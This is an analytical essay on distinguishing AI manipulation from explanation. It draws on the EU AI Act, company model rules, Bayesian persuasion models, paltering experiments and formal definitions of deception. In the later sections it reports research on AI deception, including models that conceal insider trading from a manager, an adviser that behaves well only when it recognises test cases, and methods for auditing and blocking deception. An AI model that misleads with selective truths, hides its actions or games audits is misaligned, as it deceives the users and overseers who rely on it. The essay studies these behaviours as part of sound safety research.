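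Philosophers call this the sorites paradox. They disagree about where the argument goes wrong, but hardly anyone accepts its conclusion. One diagnosis uses degrees of truth. Let "he is not bald" have the value 1 at 100,000 hairs and 0 at none, and let it lose 1/100,000 with every hair. Each step of the argument says that if he is not bald with *n* hairs, he is not bald with *n* − 1. A standard rule for such a conditional subtracts the truth lost between its two halves from 1:

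value of "if *A*, then *B*" = 1 − (value of *A* − value of *B*) = 1 − 0.00001 = 0.99999

People accept each step because it is very nearly true. But the tiny losses of truth add up over 100,000 steps, so the argument starts with a true statement and ends with a false one. Other philosophers think baldness begins at an exact number of hairs that nobody can discover. On both views, there is still a difference between a bald man and a hairy one.

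The argument also works in reverse. If we start with the bald man and add one hair at a time, we can conclude that everyone is bald. In the same way, someone could start from Nell's simple request and argue that her midnight scheme was innocent, or start from the scheme and argue that every request for a loan is manipulative. Because the same reasoning supports both conclusions, it gives us no reason to believe either. The lack of a sharp line does mean that careful people will disagree about some cases, and that any rule will treat some nearly identical cases differently.

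Baldness is simpler than manipulation, though, because it depends more or less on the number of hairs alone. With ten features, one influence is clearly more manipulative than another if it scores at least as high on all of them and higher on at least one. If each influence scores higher than the other on some feature, we cannot rank them by these features alone.

Suppose Nell could either nag Owen openly every day for a month or make her single remark about the funeral. The nagging scores 9 out of 10 for intensity and 1 for concealment, and the remark scores 3 and 8. With equal weights, the remark is more manipulative, by 11 to 10. If intensity counts double, the nagging is more manipulative, by 19 to 14. These numbers are invented, but any real scoring scheme would also need weights. Choosing them requires a judgment about what matters in influence, which more careful measurement of the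 nagging and the remark would not settle.

Honest explanation isn't at the bottom of the scale either. Smith's lie scores close to zero on nearly everything in Cohen's list, and so does saying nothing. A good teacher scores higher than Smith on several features, because she plans her lesson carefully, works out how her pupils think and knows which mistakes they tend to make. She is an honest explainer because she is trying to give them an accurate understanding, and that aim is not one of the ten features. So even if Cohen is right that manipulation comes in degrees, explanation and manipulation need not be the two ends of one line, since someone can become less manipulative without getting any closer to honest explanation.

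### Doing without a definition

Sophie Gibert argues that important moral questions about manipulation can be answered without defining it. Anne Barnhill similarly suggests that, in applied ethics, we can identify the feature that prompted the charge of manipulation and ask whether influence with that feature is a problem. Owen could complain that Nell chose to ask him at midnight because he was tired, and she could defend herself or apologise, without either of them defining manipulation.

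This approach fits well with Cohen's further claim, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, that no feature that makes actions wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case of manipulation. If so, a high score on his list would not show that anyone had done wrong. Friends who organise a surprise party, for example, plan for weeks, conceal what they are doing and exploit their knowledge of the guest of honour's habits. It makes more sense to ask what is objectionable about a particular influence than how manipulative it is.

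The approach works less well when a rule has to apply to strangers in advance. A company needs to know whether a product is legal before releasing it, so it can't wait until someone is upset and then discuss which feature upset them. A rule can draw a useful line even where no natural one exists. A driver doing 31 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than one doing 29, but a limit of 30 still makes a street safer. Nothing measures manipulation the way a speedometer measures speed, so those who write the rules must also choose whether to measure the method, the intent or the outcome.

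### The European Union's prohibition

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, combines all three. Its main rule on manipulation covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else. A companion rule covers systems that, instead of using such techniques, exploit a vulnerability due to someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

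The phrase "objective or effect" means that a company cannot escape the rule simply by showing that it never meant to distort anyone's behaviour. The Act's preamble adds that nobody needs to have intended the harm. The rule therefore depends mainly on method and outcome. It is still vague, because each condition contains a word of degree, such as "materially", "appreciably" or "significant". Lawyers can now argue separately about how much distortion, impairment and harm is enough, instead of having one larger argument about where manipulation begins.

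The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which are not binding (Pingen, 2025, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*), offer some help in separating manipulation from lawful persuasion. The distortion has to go beyond "lawful persuasion", according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The Commission associates lawful persuasion with openness about the system's purpose, accurate information and respect for people's freedom to decide, and such persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason. Manipulation typically relies on hidden techniques that exploit people's biases or weaknesses. The Commission's approach resembles Susser and colleagues' account of manipulation as hidden influence, but it also requires harm.

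The recruiting adviser, which picks true sentences to win consent for surgery, is a hard case for the Act. It does not disclose that aim, so it probably does not qualify as lawful persuasion, and some patients have an operation that they would otherwise have refused. It is less clear whether they have suffered significant harm. Surgery is a standard treatment for appendicitis, most patients recover well, and they no longer have to worry about another attack. But some of them would have kept a healthy appendix for life, so they had the operation needlessly. A regulator could reasonably decide either way. The harm condition keeps the prohibition from covering ordinary advertising, but it also allows manipulation that does only modest damage.

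### Sunstein's right against manipulation

Cass Sunstein's 2025 book proposes a legal right against manipulation and applies it to AI, deepfakes, nudges, social pressure and "sludge", meaning deliberate obstacles such as an hour-long procedure for cancelling a subscription. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his approach as pragmatic. Sunstein doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday concept, but he thinks an approximate one is enough to identify the kinds of manipulation governments should regulate.

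Under his earlier working definition, which Cohen quotes, an attempt to influence someone is more manipulative the further it falls short of "sufficiently" engaging that person's ability to think the choice over. Both the amount of manipulation and the standard for avoiding it are therefore matters of degree. Cohen points out that what counts as sufficient depends on prevailing norms, so a court would have to look at what people in a given setting normally tolerate. Because the definition is about method, it would cover a harmless trick, which Article 5 does not.

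*Defining Manipulation*, the opening chapter of Sunstein's book, includes the example of a social media platform designed to maximize engagement. Its AI learns which videos each user is likely to click on, whether they are about tennis, shoes or the latest conspiracy theory. A tennis fan who watches three matches' worth of highlights has arguably got what she wanted. Another user watches conspiracy videos until four in the morning and later wishes he had gone to bed. The platform chose both sets of videos by the same rule, and neither viewer deliberated much. A right that depends on deliberation therefore seems to treat them alike, which will look wrong to anyone who thinks that only the second viewer has a complaint.

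### The companies' own rules

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published rules for how their models should behave. These rules can prohibit much more than the law does, because the companies can train a model to avoid conduct that no court would punish. The companies also interpret the rules themselves.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* said that OpenAI's models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda". The *Model Spec* (2025) forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and lists psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as examples of steering. OpenAI has since revised the document, and its *Model Release Notes* for August 18, 2026 describe changes on other subjects,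 including conversations with teenagers, false premises in users' questions and clarity about what a model can do.

Every short explanation emphasises some facts over others, so the rule would be unworkable if it prohibited all selective emphasis. It has to target emphasis that serves an agenda, which makes it mainly a rule about intent. Its wording leaves unclear how it applies when the agenda is someone else's. If a hospital tells the assistant to recommend surgery wherever the evidence allows it, the assistant has no stake in the result, but the patient gets the same one-sided message as if it did. OpenAI's other rules limit what a business can order a model to do, but someone still has to decide whether a lawful preference for one reasonable treatment is ordinary customisation or an agenda that the patient ought to know about.

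The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models focuses on the method of influence. Under it, Claude should influence people through legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument. Claude may appeal to their emotions or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it should not exploit psychological weaknesses. The constitution treats unwillingness to disclose a method of influence as a warning sign. A separate honesty rule forbids deliberately creating false impressions, including through true statements and selective emphasis, so intent matters as well as method.

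The constitution also lets Claude choose, out of compassion, what to emphasise, and the two provisions can conflict. Suppose a man's father has died of a stroke, and he asks whether calling an ambulance an hour earlier would have saved him. It might have. Claude could truthfully begin with how easy the early signs are to miss and how quickly he acted once he recognised them. If he takes comfort from this and still understands that the hour may have mattered, Claude has been kind and honest. But he may take comfort only because he concludes that the hour made no difference. If he asks nothing more, Claude has to choose between correcting a grieving man unprompted and leaving him with a false belief that its emphasis encouraged.

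## How true statements can mislead

The grieving man could form a false belief without hearing a false sentence. Stuart Armstrong argues that, because this can happen, we can't separate manipulation from explanation by looking at what the speaker says. Economists have studied the same problem for decades and have exact results on how far someone can steer a listener without lying.

### Armstrong's argument and the replies to it

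Armstrong argues that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to influence people, because it will sometimes need them to act. A friendly AI has a further reason, because it would want people to be happy, and happiness is a state of mind. Armstrong therefore expects both friendly and hostile systems to try to influence people, and asks whether a rule could allow only explanation.

Explainers and manipulators can use the same techniques and say only true things, so a rule for telling them apart would have to depend on whether the listener ends up understanding the situation better. Armstrong doubts that anyone can measure this cleanly. Armstrong also objects that a developer who rewards an AI for producing understanding is rewarding it for putting people into particular mental states, which Armstrong considers a reward for manipulation.

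One commenter replied that a teacher who wants her pupils to understand would then count as manipulating them, and that teachers seem to measure understanding well enough. Armstrong answered that some religious groups see secular education as indoctrination, so telling education from indoctrination requires a value judgment. This answer is stronger for sex education, where parents disagree about what children should learn, than for arithmetic, where hardly anyone disputes whether a pupil can add a half and a third.

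The objection about mental states also seems too broad. Suppose a hospital rewards its AI adviser whenever a patient believes that surgery is best. The adviser then gains by hiding new evidence in favour of antibiotics. If the hospital instead rewards it whenever the patient's estimates match the trial results, it gains nothing by hiding the evidence. Both rewards depend on what the patient believes, but the second also depends on the facts. In practice, though, the hospital would have to quiz patients to check their estimates, and the adviser might learn to coach them for the quiz.

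Another commenter, whose question had prompted the essay, pointed out that Armstrong had shown only that some naive definitions of manipulation fail, which is much easier than showing that no definition could work. People can also tell things apart without a definition, as they did with gold and pyrite long before anyone knew what gold was.

Another reply was that explanation may be easier to specify than manipulation. In computer security, a system that runs only approved programs is typically safer than one that blocks known bad programs, because attackers keep writing new ones. An AI could similarly be limited to approved ways of explaining. Armstrong thinks that explanation can be defined, but is not confident that "explanation with no manipulation" can be. The same message can both explain and manipulate. For example, a surgeon may describe an operation accurately and teach the patient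 a lot, but still choose the order and emphasis to get the patient to sign the consent form.

Armstrong sees some hope. Developers could ban particular manipulative practices and give an AI values close to human ones, so that it has less to gain from steering people.

### Better beliefs and a worse choice

An example from the same discussion shows that even a perfect measure of understanding would not be enough. A gambler choosing between two slot machines expects A to pay an average of £1 a play and B to pay £2, so she plays B. Both estimates are too high, since A actually pays 50p and B about 67p, but she is right that B pays more.

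A friend then shows her a long, genuine record of payouts from B, but nothing about A. She correctly lowers her estimate for B to about 67p. Her estimate for A is still £1, so she switches to A and loses about 17p a play. Her estimate for B was £1.33 too high and is now almost exactly right, so the record has made her beliefs much more accurate but left her worse off.

A short record can be enough. Suppose she is as uncertain about each machine's average as individual payouts are variable. Her starting estimate then carries the same weight as one observed play, and after *n* plays of B that average two-thirds of a pound, her estimate for B in pounds is

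(2 + 2*n*/3) / (*n* + 1)

This equals 1 after three plays and falls to 0.93 after four, so four true observations make her switch.

If she keeps playing, she will correct the mistake. Even after she has seen the long record, three plays of A averaging 50p are enough to lower her estimate for A to about 63p, so she returns to B. A patient who has chosen an operation based on one-sided evidence cannot correct the mistake by choosing again.

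The commenter who proposed the example would call it manipulation if the friend did it on purpose. A friend who had only watched machine B might show her the same record in good faith.

One possible fix is to test whether the listener decides better, rather than whether she knows more. Another participant suggested choosing facts by their *value of information*, meaning how much they should improve the listener's decisions. One difficulty is that this value is normally calculated from the listener's own beliefs, and by that calculation free evidence never has a negative expected value. The gambler would be right to want B's record, because only someone who knows what both machines pay can foresee that it will hurt her. A second difficulty is that some true news makes a person sadder without improving any decision, and telling it to them doesn't seem manipulative.

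### Persuading a perfectly rational judge

The gambler might have protected herself by asking why her friend had shown her only one record, but asking such questions does not always help. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a listener who knows exactly what the speaker is doing and reasons perfectly, yet still does what the speaker wants far more often than the facts warrant.

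The speaker is a prosecutor who wants convictions, whether or not the defendants are guilty. The listener is a judge who wants to reach the right verdict, and convicts if the defendant is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call. The judge knows these choices, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the full outcome honestly.

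A judge faces 100 defendants, of whom 30 are guilty. Without an investigation, she acquits them all, because each is probably innocent. With a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30 who are guilty. But the prosecutor can get more convictions with a test that flags every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. It flags 60 people, 30 guilty and 30 innocent. Each flagged defendant is therefore 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict all 60. She acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent.

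No investigation could get him more than 60 convictions. For a rational judge, the probabilities of guilt that she reaches after the various reports must average out to the 0.3 she started with. Here, they do:

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3

If the judge convicts a share *c* of defendants, and each must have at least a 0.5 probability of guilt, then 0.5*c* cannot exceed 0.3, the share who are guilty, so *c* cannot exceed 0.6. The prosecutor reaches this limit by giving her just enough evidence to convict. Completely clearing the other 40% loses him no convictions, since she would have acquitted them anyway.

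The judge's verdicts are no more accurate than if she had never heard from the prosecutor. Without the test, she is right about the 70 innocent defendants, and with it she is right about 40 innocent defendants and 30 guilty ones, which is also 70. But the test does make her beliefs more accurate. The average squared difference between her probability of guilt and the truth (counting guilt as 1 and innocence as 0) falls from 0.21 to 0.15.

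The prosecutor leaves the listener understanding more than she did before, so he passes as an explainer if that is the only test. But he could have informed her better, because a perfect investigation would have left no gap between her belief and the truth. A test based on understanding therefore has to compare how well he informed her with how well he could have, which requires knowing what the speaker could have found out or revealed.

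A stricter judge convicts fewer innocent defendants. If she convicts only when guilt is at least 90% likely, the same calculation caps convictions at about 33 of the 100 defendants, including the 30 guilty ones and about three innocent ones. Robertson shows that a prosecutor can still gain when the judge is extremely averse to wrongful convictions, as long as he does not underestimate her aversion. If he designs his test for a judge who requires a 50% probability of guilt but faces one who requires 90%, she acquits everyone.

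These results depend on the prosecutor being unable to hide or distort his findings. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that this is realistic in some settings. For example, the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland* required prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and medical journals require researchers to register trials in advance. Speakers who can't bind themselves this way can never gain more than the model allows. But that limit assumes that listeners interpret every message correctly. An AI adviser may follow a fixed rule, as the prosecutor does, but patients don't know the rule and may misjudge what the adviser's messages imply.

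### When silence gives the speaker away

In an older type of model, the speaker already knows the facts and can withhold them but not falsify them. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) found that buyers in this situation assume anything a salesman withholds is unfavourable to his product, which can force him to reveal everything.

Suppose the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and every seller has an inspection certificate that he can show for free but can't forge. If nobody showed a certificate, buyers would assume an average quality of 50, so sellers with cars above 50 would show theirs. Buyers would then realise that the remaining cars average only 25, so sellers with cars between 25 and 50 would show theirs too. This repeats until only the owner of the worst car has nothing to gain by disclosing. Buyers learn the quality of every car, even though sellers with below-average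 cars would have done better if nobody had disclosed.

For this to work, buyers must know that the seller has the information. Suppose that half of all sellers, regardless of the quality of their cars, have no certificate. A silent seller may then have nothing to hide. Let *v* be the quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, that buyers assume when a seller is silent. Sellers with certificates stay silent only if their cars are worse than *v*, so *v* has to equal the average quality of those cars and the cars without certificates:

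*v* = (0.5 + *v*²/2) / (1 + *v*)

The solution is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. On the original scale, a seller whose car is certified at 10 can withhold the certificate and sell the car for the price of a car rated 41.

Disclosure must also be cheap and easy to verify, and buyers must know what the seller wants them to believe. A patient who does not know whether his adviser favours surgery or antibiotics cannot tell which way to correct for the adviser's silence. In *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, Wu (2022) identifies conditions for full disclosure in a more general version of the model.

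Short explanations fail the first condition particularly badly. Even an honest adviser limited to five sentences has to leave out most of what it knows, so the patient can infer little from any one omission. He may not know that appendicoliths exist, and if he doesn't, he won't notice that the adviser left them out. Scepticism works much better where everyone knows which questions to ask, such as whether a car has been in an accident.

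### Supplying the interpretation

A speaker can mislead even people who have all the facts, by telling them what those facts mean. In *Using Models to Persuade* (2021), Joshua Schwartzstein and Adi Sunderam study a listener who already has the data. A persuader offers her a story about how the data arose. She adopts it if it makes the data more probable than her own story did, and then reasons correctly from it, even if the story is false.

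For example, suppose that half of all investment funds are good and beat the market in three years out of four, while the rest are poor and beat it in one year out of four. One fund trailed the market for three years and then beat it for three. If all six years count equally, this record has a probability of 27/4096 whether the fund is good or poor, so an investor who has seen it should still give the fund a 50% chance of being good.

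An investor thinks a fund is equally likely to be good, succeeding in any given year with probability 3/4, or bad, succeeding with probability 1/4. It fails for three years and then succeeds for three, which leaves her estimate that it is good at 50%. A salesman truthfully tells her that the fund changed managers after the third year, and suggests judging it only on its record since then. If the two managers' abilities are unrelated, the six-year record has a probability of 196/4096, compared with 27/4096 if the fund's quality stayed the same. His explanation fits the record about seven times better than hers, so she adopts it and raises her estimate to 96%. But the same committee picked the shares in all six years, so her original 50% was correct.

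The salesman could see the record before choosing his story, and the investor did not account for that. If the record had been different, the salesman might have pointed to a new office or a change in the law instead.

Such stories can raise a listener's belief in a claim only so far. Let *p* be the probability she initially gives the claim, and *F* the probability that her own story gives the data. She will only adopt a story that gives the data a probability of at least *F*, so by Bayes's rule the story cannot raise her belief in the claim above *p*/*F*. If *p* is 0.1 and *F* is 0.4, the limit is 25%. People are therefore easier to mislead in this way when they have no good explanation of their own, which is usually when they ask for one.

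### How real listeners respond

Real people do not calculate as carefully as these imaginary listeners. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) tested how well people cope with *paltering*, or misleading someone with true statements. In one experiment, 80 students each played the owner of a piece of land and negotiated face to face with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth $36–44 million for ordinary housing but more than $60 million for commercial development, which the buyer planned.

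Each seller asked whether the buyer would use the land commercially. Some buyers told the truth, some falsely said they would build housing, and others paltered with replies such as "We have only ever developed residential property before." The sellers then privately wrote down the lowest price they would accept. Finally, they learned the buyer's real plan and rated his honesty from 1 to 7.

| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price | Honesty rating afterwards |
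|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.64 million | 5.99 |
| Misleading truth | 8% | $46.46 million | 2.98 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.23 million | 2.32 |

Misleading truths worked about as well as lies, and the differences between the two groups were not statistically significant. Until they learned the plan, sellers trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally. A sceptical seller could have noticed that the buyer had not answered a yes-or-no question and wondered why, as Milgrom's buyers would, but very few seem to have done so. The sample was small, but the gap between 92% and 8% is far too large to be due to chance.

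Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, brought little overall gain in an online experiment with 98 pairs of real participants. Buyers told to palter made $1.6 million more per deal than those told to be honest, but 15% of their negotiations ended without a deal, compared with 2% in the honest group. With failed negotiations included, the two groups earned almost the same. Buyers in the paltering group rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while their counterparts rated it at 2.8. A speaker's sense of their own honesty is evidently a poor guide to whether they misled the listener.

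One co-author, Francesca Gino, has been accused of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* lists who collected the data for each study in this paper. Three of the other four authors report that Gino helped only with a survey of 184 executives, and the fourth does not know. In that survey, 52% of the executives said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations, and 21% said they lied. The two negotiation experiments do not depend on the survey.

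Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) studied misleading content on a much larger scale. They showed thousands of people headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured the effect on their intention to get vaccinated, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). They used the results to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine links widely viewed on Facebook in early 2021, and combined each prediction with the link's number of views.

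Researchers estimated that unflagged stories casting doubt on vaccines lowered vaccination intentions by 2.28 percentage points per Facebook user, according to CIDRAP's *Study*. That was 46 times the 0.05-point effect of links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation. The flagged links did more harm per view, but they made up only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views. The most-viewed link, with 54.9 million views, was a *Chicago Tribune* story headlined "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine", followed by a note that health officials were investigating. It had more than six times as many views as all flagged links together.

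Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* calls this sort of article factual. But "unflagged" means only that Facebook's fact-checkers had not marked a story as false, so some of the 2.28 points may come from false stories they missed. The estimates are also extrapolations of people's intentions, not counts of missed vaccinations. The 46-fold difference mostly reflects how many people saw each kind of story, so it does not show that a misleading truth is more persuasive than a lie.

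The *Tribune* headline also shows that a true statement can mislead without anyone intending it to, since an editor trying to inform readers could have chosen the same words as a campaigner trying to scare them. Suppose one middle-aged person in 10,000 dies in any given fortnight. If a million middle-aged people are vaccinated, about 100 will die within two weeks even if the vaccine is harmless. Readers need that number to interpret a single death, but a headline has no room for it. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but MIT Sloan notes that most people who see a headline on social media probably never click through.

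### What one message can reveal

Therefore, neither the truth of a message nor its effect on the listener's beliefs is enough to separate explanation from manipulation. But a single message can still be some evidence about where it came from. Suppose an observer knows that a court uses either the prosecutor's slanted test or a perfect one, and thinks the two equally likely. She hears that the test has flagged a defendant. The slanted test flags 60% of defendants and the perfect one 30%, so the odds are now two to one that the court uses the slanted test.

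How strongly the report suggests that the test is the slanted one depends on what she can find out about the case for herself. If she doesn't know whether the defendant is guilty, the report is weak evidence. If she knows that he is guilty, it is no evidence, because both tests flag every guilty person. If she knows that he is innocent, it is proof. A patient reading an AI's account of his own scan usually can't find out much for himself, while a radiologist can.

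Even proof that the test is slanted would not show that anyone meant to slant it. A laboratory with poor equipment and no interest in convicting anyone might also flag three of every seven innocent people. To rule out accidental error, the observer would need to know why the court uses this test, or whether it would switch to a better one.

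## Telling manipulation from explanation by the speaker's aim

Suppose two AI advisers answer questions about a drug that works for 70% of patients. Both can tell from a blood test whether it will work for the person asking. The careful adviser recommends the drug only when it will work, and the promoting adviser recommends it every time. They word their recommendations identically, so a patient whom the drug will help can't tell from the message which adviser he has.

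An auditor who knows how each case turned out can usually tell the careful adviser from the promoting one. The drug works for 70% of patients, so ten random cases have about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of including at least one failure. The careful adviser will have advised that patient against the drug, while the promoting adviser will have recommended it. If the auditor can choose her cases, she needs to check only one failure. Random checks take longer when failures are rare. If a drug fails 5% of patients, ten cases include a failure only 40% of the time, and she needs 59 for a 95% chance of seeing one.

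A careful adviser may also make mistakes. If it wrongly recommends the drug in one out of ten cases where the drug fails, a single bad recommendation raises the odds that she is auditing the promoter only tenfold. A second raises them tenfold again, provided the mistakes are independent.

All this assumes that the auditor knows the right answers. She can wait to see whether a drug worked, but she can't learn that way whether a patient ought to have cared more about extra years or about side effects. The audit also assumes that the advisers behave the same way when someone is testing them. A promoting adviser that recognised test cases could be careful with those and promote the drug to everyone else. Good test results would then be no evidence of how it treats real patients, which is a reason to audit past conversations instead of staged ones.

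Even a perfect audit of this kind identifies the adviser's rule but not the aim behind it. Another adviser might recommend the drug to everyone because it has misread the trials as showing that the drug works for all patients. Its transcripts would match the promoter's in every case. To distinguish the two, the auditor has to change something other than the patient. She could show both advisers the correct trial results and see which one stops recommending the drug to everyone, or move the sales commission to a rival drug and see which one starts recommending that drug instead.

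*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar pair of examples. One AI agent tells a person to stand up because their vital signs suggest a health risk, and another gives the same nudge mainly to satisfy an insurer's rule. To tell the two apart, an auditor would look for moments when the person needs to stand to meet the rule but not for their health. The paper holds that current frameworks cannot yet reliably distinguish between support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation by such agents.

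### Definitions that refer to aims

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four components that a definition of AI manipulation might use. A system has an *incentive* to influence someone if doing so would increase its reward in training. It has *intent* if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the influence affects some objective. *Covertness* is how unaware the person is of the way the system is trying to change them. On one account the paper cites, an action causes *harm* if the person would have been better off overall without it.

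Incentives are the easiest to identify from a system's design. Researchers draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each variable, such as the system's action, to the variables it affects, such as its reward. If a path of arrows leads from the action to the reward through the patient's beliefs, the system has an incentive to control those beliefs. The promoting adviser has this incentive because changing the patient's beliefs leads him to buy the drug, which earns the adviser reward. But a careful adviser that earns reward when patients recover has it too, because its patients recover by believing good advice. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about software that chooses the order of maths exercises, which would be useless if it had no incentive to change what students believe.

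A system may also have an incentive to manipulate people but never learn to act on it. There is also a tiny chance that an untrained system could manipulate someone by accident. Requiring intent excludes such accidents, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent.

Requiring manipulation to be covert again raises the problem of the open guilt trip. Like Susser and colleagues, Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert, and they class influence that the person knows about as either persuasion or coercion. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) apply incentives, intent and covertness to the Act's ban on purposefully manipulative techniques. They treat covertness as a useful proxy that sometimes fails, and they give guilt trips as the classic example.

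Judging harm requires a baseline. To say that a video site made someone's tastes worse, one has to decide whether the alternative is a rival site, random videos or no videos at all, and then estimate how those tastes would have developed under that alternative.

Deception has a more exact definition, which Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed in 2023 for games between agents. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) illustrates it with a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and an opponent who sees the move then decides whether to attack. The opponent does best by attacking only a weak signaller. The signaller scores 2 for avoiding an attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

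An honest weak signaller retreats, is attacked and scores 1. But if the signaller always defends, its move carries no information about its strength. The opponent then doesn't attack, because the signaller is probably strong, and a weak signaller scores 2.

In the definition, agent *S* deceives agent *T* about a claim *φ* if

1. *S* intentionally causes *T*'s decision,
2. *T* believes *φ*, and *φ* is false, and
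3. *S* does not believe *φ*.

Belief and intention are defined here by behaviour. An agent believes *φ* if it acts as though it had observed that *φ* is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that *φ* is false. When the signaller is weak, the opponent believes the signaller is strong, because the opponent holds off just as it would after seeing proof of strength, and would attack after seeing proof of weakness. The signaller does not believe that it is strong, since it defends whether it is strong or weak.

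Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. The test is whether the agent would change its policy if the outcome were guaranteed whatever it did. If the opponent could never attack, a weak signaller would do better to retreat and score 3, so it must be defending to prevent an attack, and all three conditions hold.

This definition gives the right result for the drug advisers. The promoting adviser recommends the drug whether or not it works, so it does not believe that the drug works. If it recommends the drug to get a patient to take it, and the patient wrongly believes the drug will help, the adviser has deceived him. The adviser that misread the trials would stop recommending the drug if it learned that the drug fails, so it believes the drug works and is only mistaken. The definition does not require *S* to say anything false,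 so it also covers misleading truths.

Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, use the definition to distinguish persuaders, who act as though their claim is true, from deceivers, who don't. They argue that this distinction is clearer for algorithms than for people, because the developer decides what an algorithm operates on. That seems right for a character in a computer game, but developers don't write a language model's beliefs into it one by one. The test also counts a lot of manipulation as persuasion. For example, a surgeon who terrifies her patient into agreeing to an operation counts as a persuader if she sincerely thinks the operation is best.

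*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) corrects an earlier definition of intention by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, and aims to pick out the specific outcomes that give an agent its reasons. In its example, an algorithm would do best if the user fell asleep, but it cannot influence whether that happens. Under the earlier definition, the algorithm intends the user to watch only in the cases where the user falls asleep, because that is the best possible outcome. This is wrong because an agent's reasons for acting have to come from what its actions can change.

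### Removing the reason to influence people

Instead of detecting a bad aim, a developer could try to build a system without one. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from what they call *delicate* parts of the world. These are things, such as a person's political beliefs, for which it is hard to specify a good reward and easy to do deliberate damage. An ordinary agent chooses the action *a* that maximises

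*U*(*a*, *Z*(*a*)),

where *U* is its reward and *Z*(*a*) is the delicate state that results from *a*. Their agent instead maximises

*U*(*a*, *Z*(*a*₀)),

where *a*₀ is a default action. It scores each option as though the delicate state would develop as it does by default, so it gains nothing by changing that state on purpose.

In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with the modified objective calculates as though the person will stay put, so pushing has no value and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path.

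Another simulation involved a system that recommends articles, with users' preferences as the delicate state. The modified objective slowed the drift in those preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. But preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Removing an incentive therefore makes a system safe only if the system's unintended side effects are harmless.

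The larger problem for an adviser is that, if patients' beliefs are delicate, the method removes the incentive to explain as well as the incentive to exaggerate. Sahbane and colleagues show this in a second game, in which an informant sees a number (0, 1 or 2) and sends a report to a guesser. The informant scores when the guess is right, but in 10% of rounds it scores more if the guesser picks a particular wrong number. When the informant's influence on the guesser is removed from training, the informant learns nothing and the guesser has no information about the number.

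Another method, *shielding*, did better. A program checked each candidate policy for deception in every possible situation and allowed only those that passed. The informant learned to report the number honestly every time. So a training method can block deception and still allow explanation, at least in a game with six possible situations and a checker that knows the truth in all of them. Shielding also needs a safe policy to start from, and Sahbane and colleagues warn that checking every situation may become intractable in larger settings.

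### Looking for the aim in a language model

A language model can face too many situations to check them all, but experimenters can still vary one thing at a time. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses the example of a system that flips two coins to explain why single outputs are not enough to establish a speaker's aim. One coin decides whether the system trades on inside information, and the other decides whether it admits doing so. A quarter of the time, it trades and hides the fact, though nothing in it selects concealment for its effect on anyone.

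Shkolnikov then tested two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each played a trading system that had used an inside tip and now had to tell its manager, Amy, whether it had received non-public information. In one version Amy already knew about the tip, so denying it could not mislead her. With no money at stake, Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher when Amy did not know about the tip than when she did, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. The chance to mislead her evidently helped produce the denial.

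The effect was 59 and 25 points when the question was worded positively, but only 8 points and 1 point when it was worded negatively. An auditor who tried only negative questions might have missed it.

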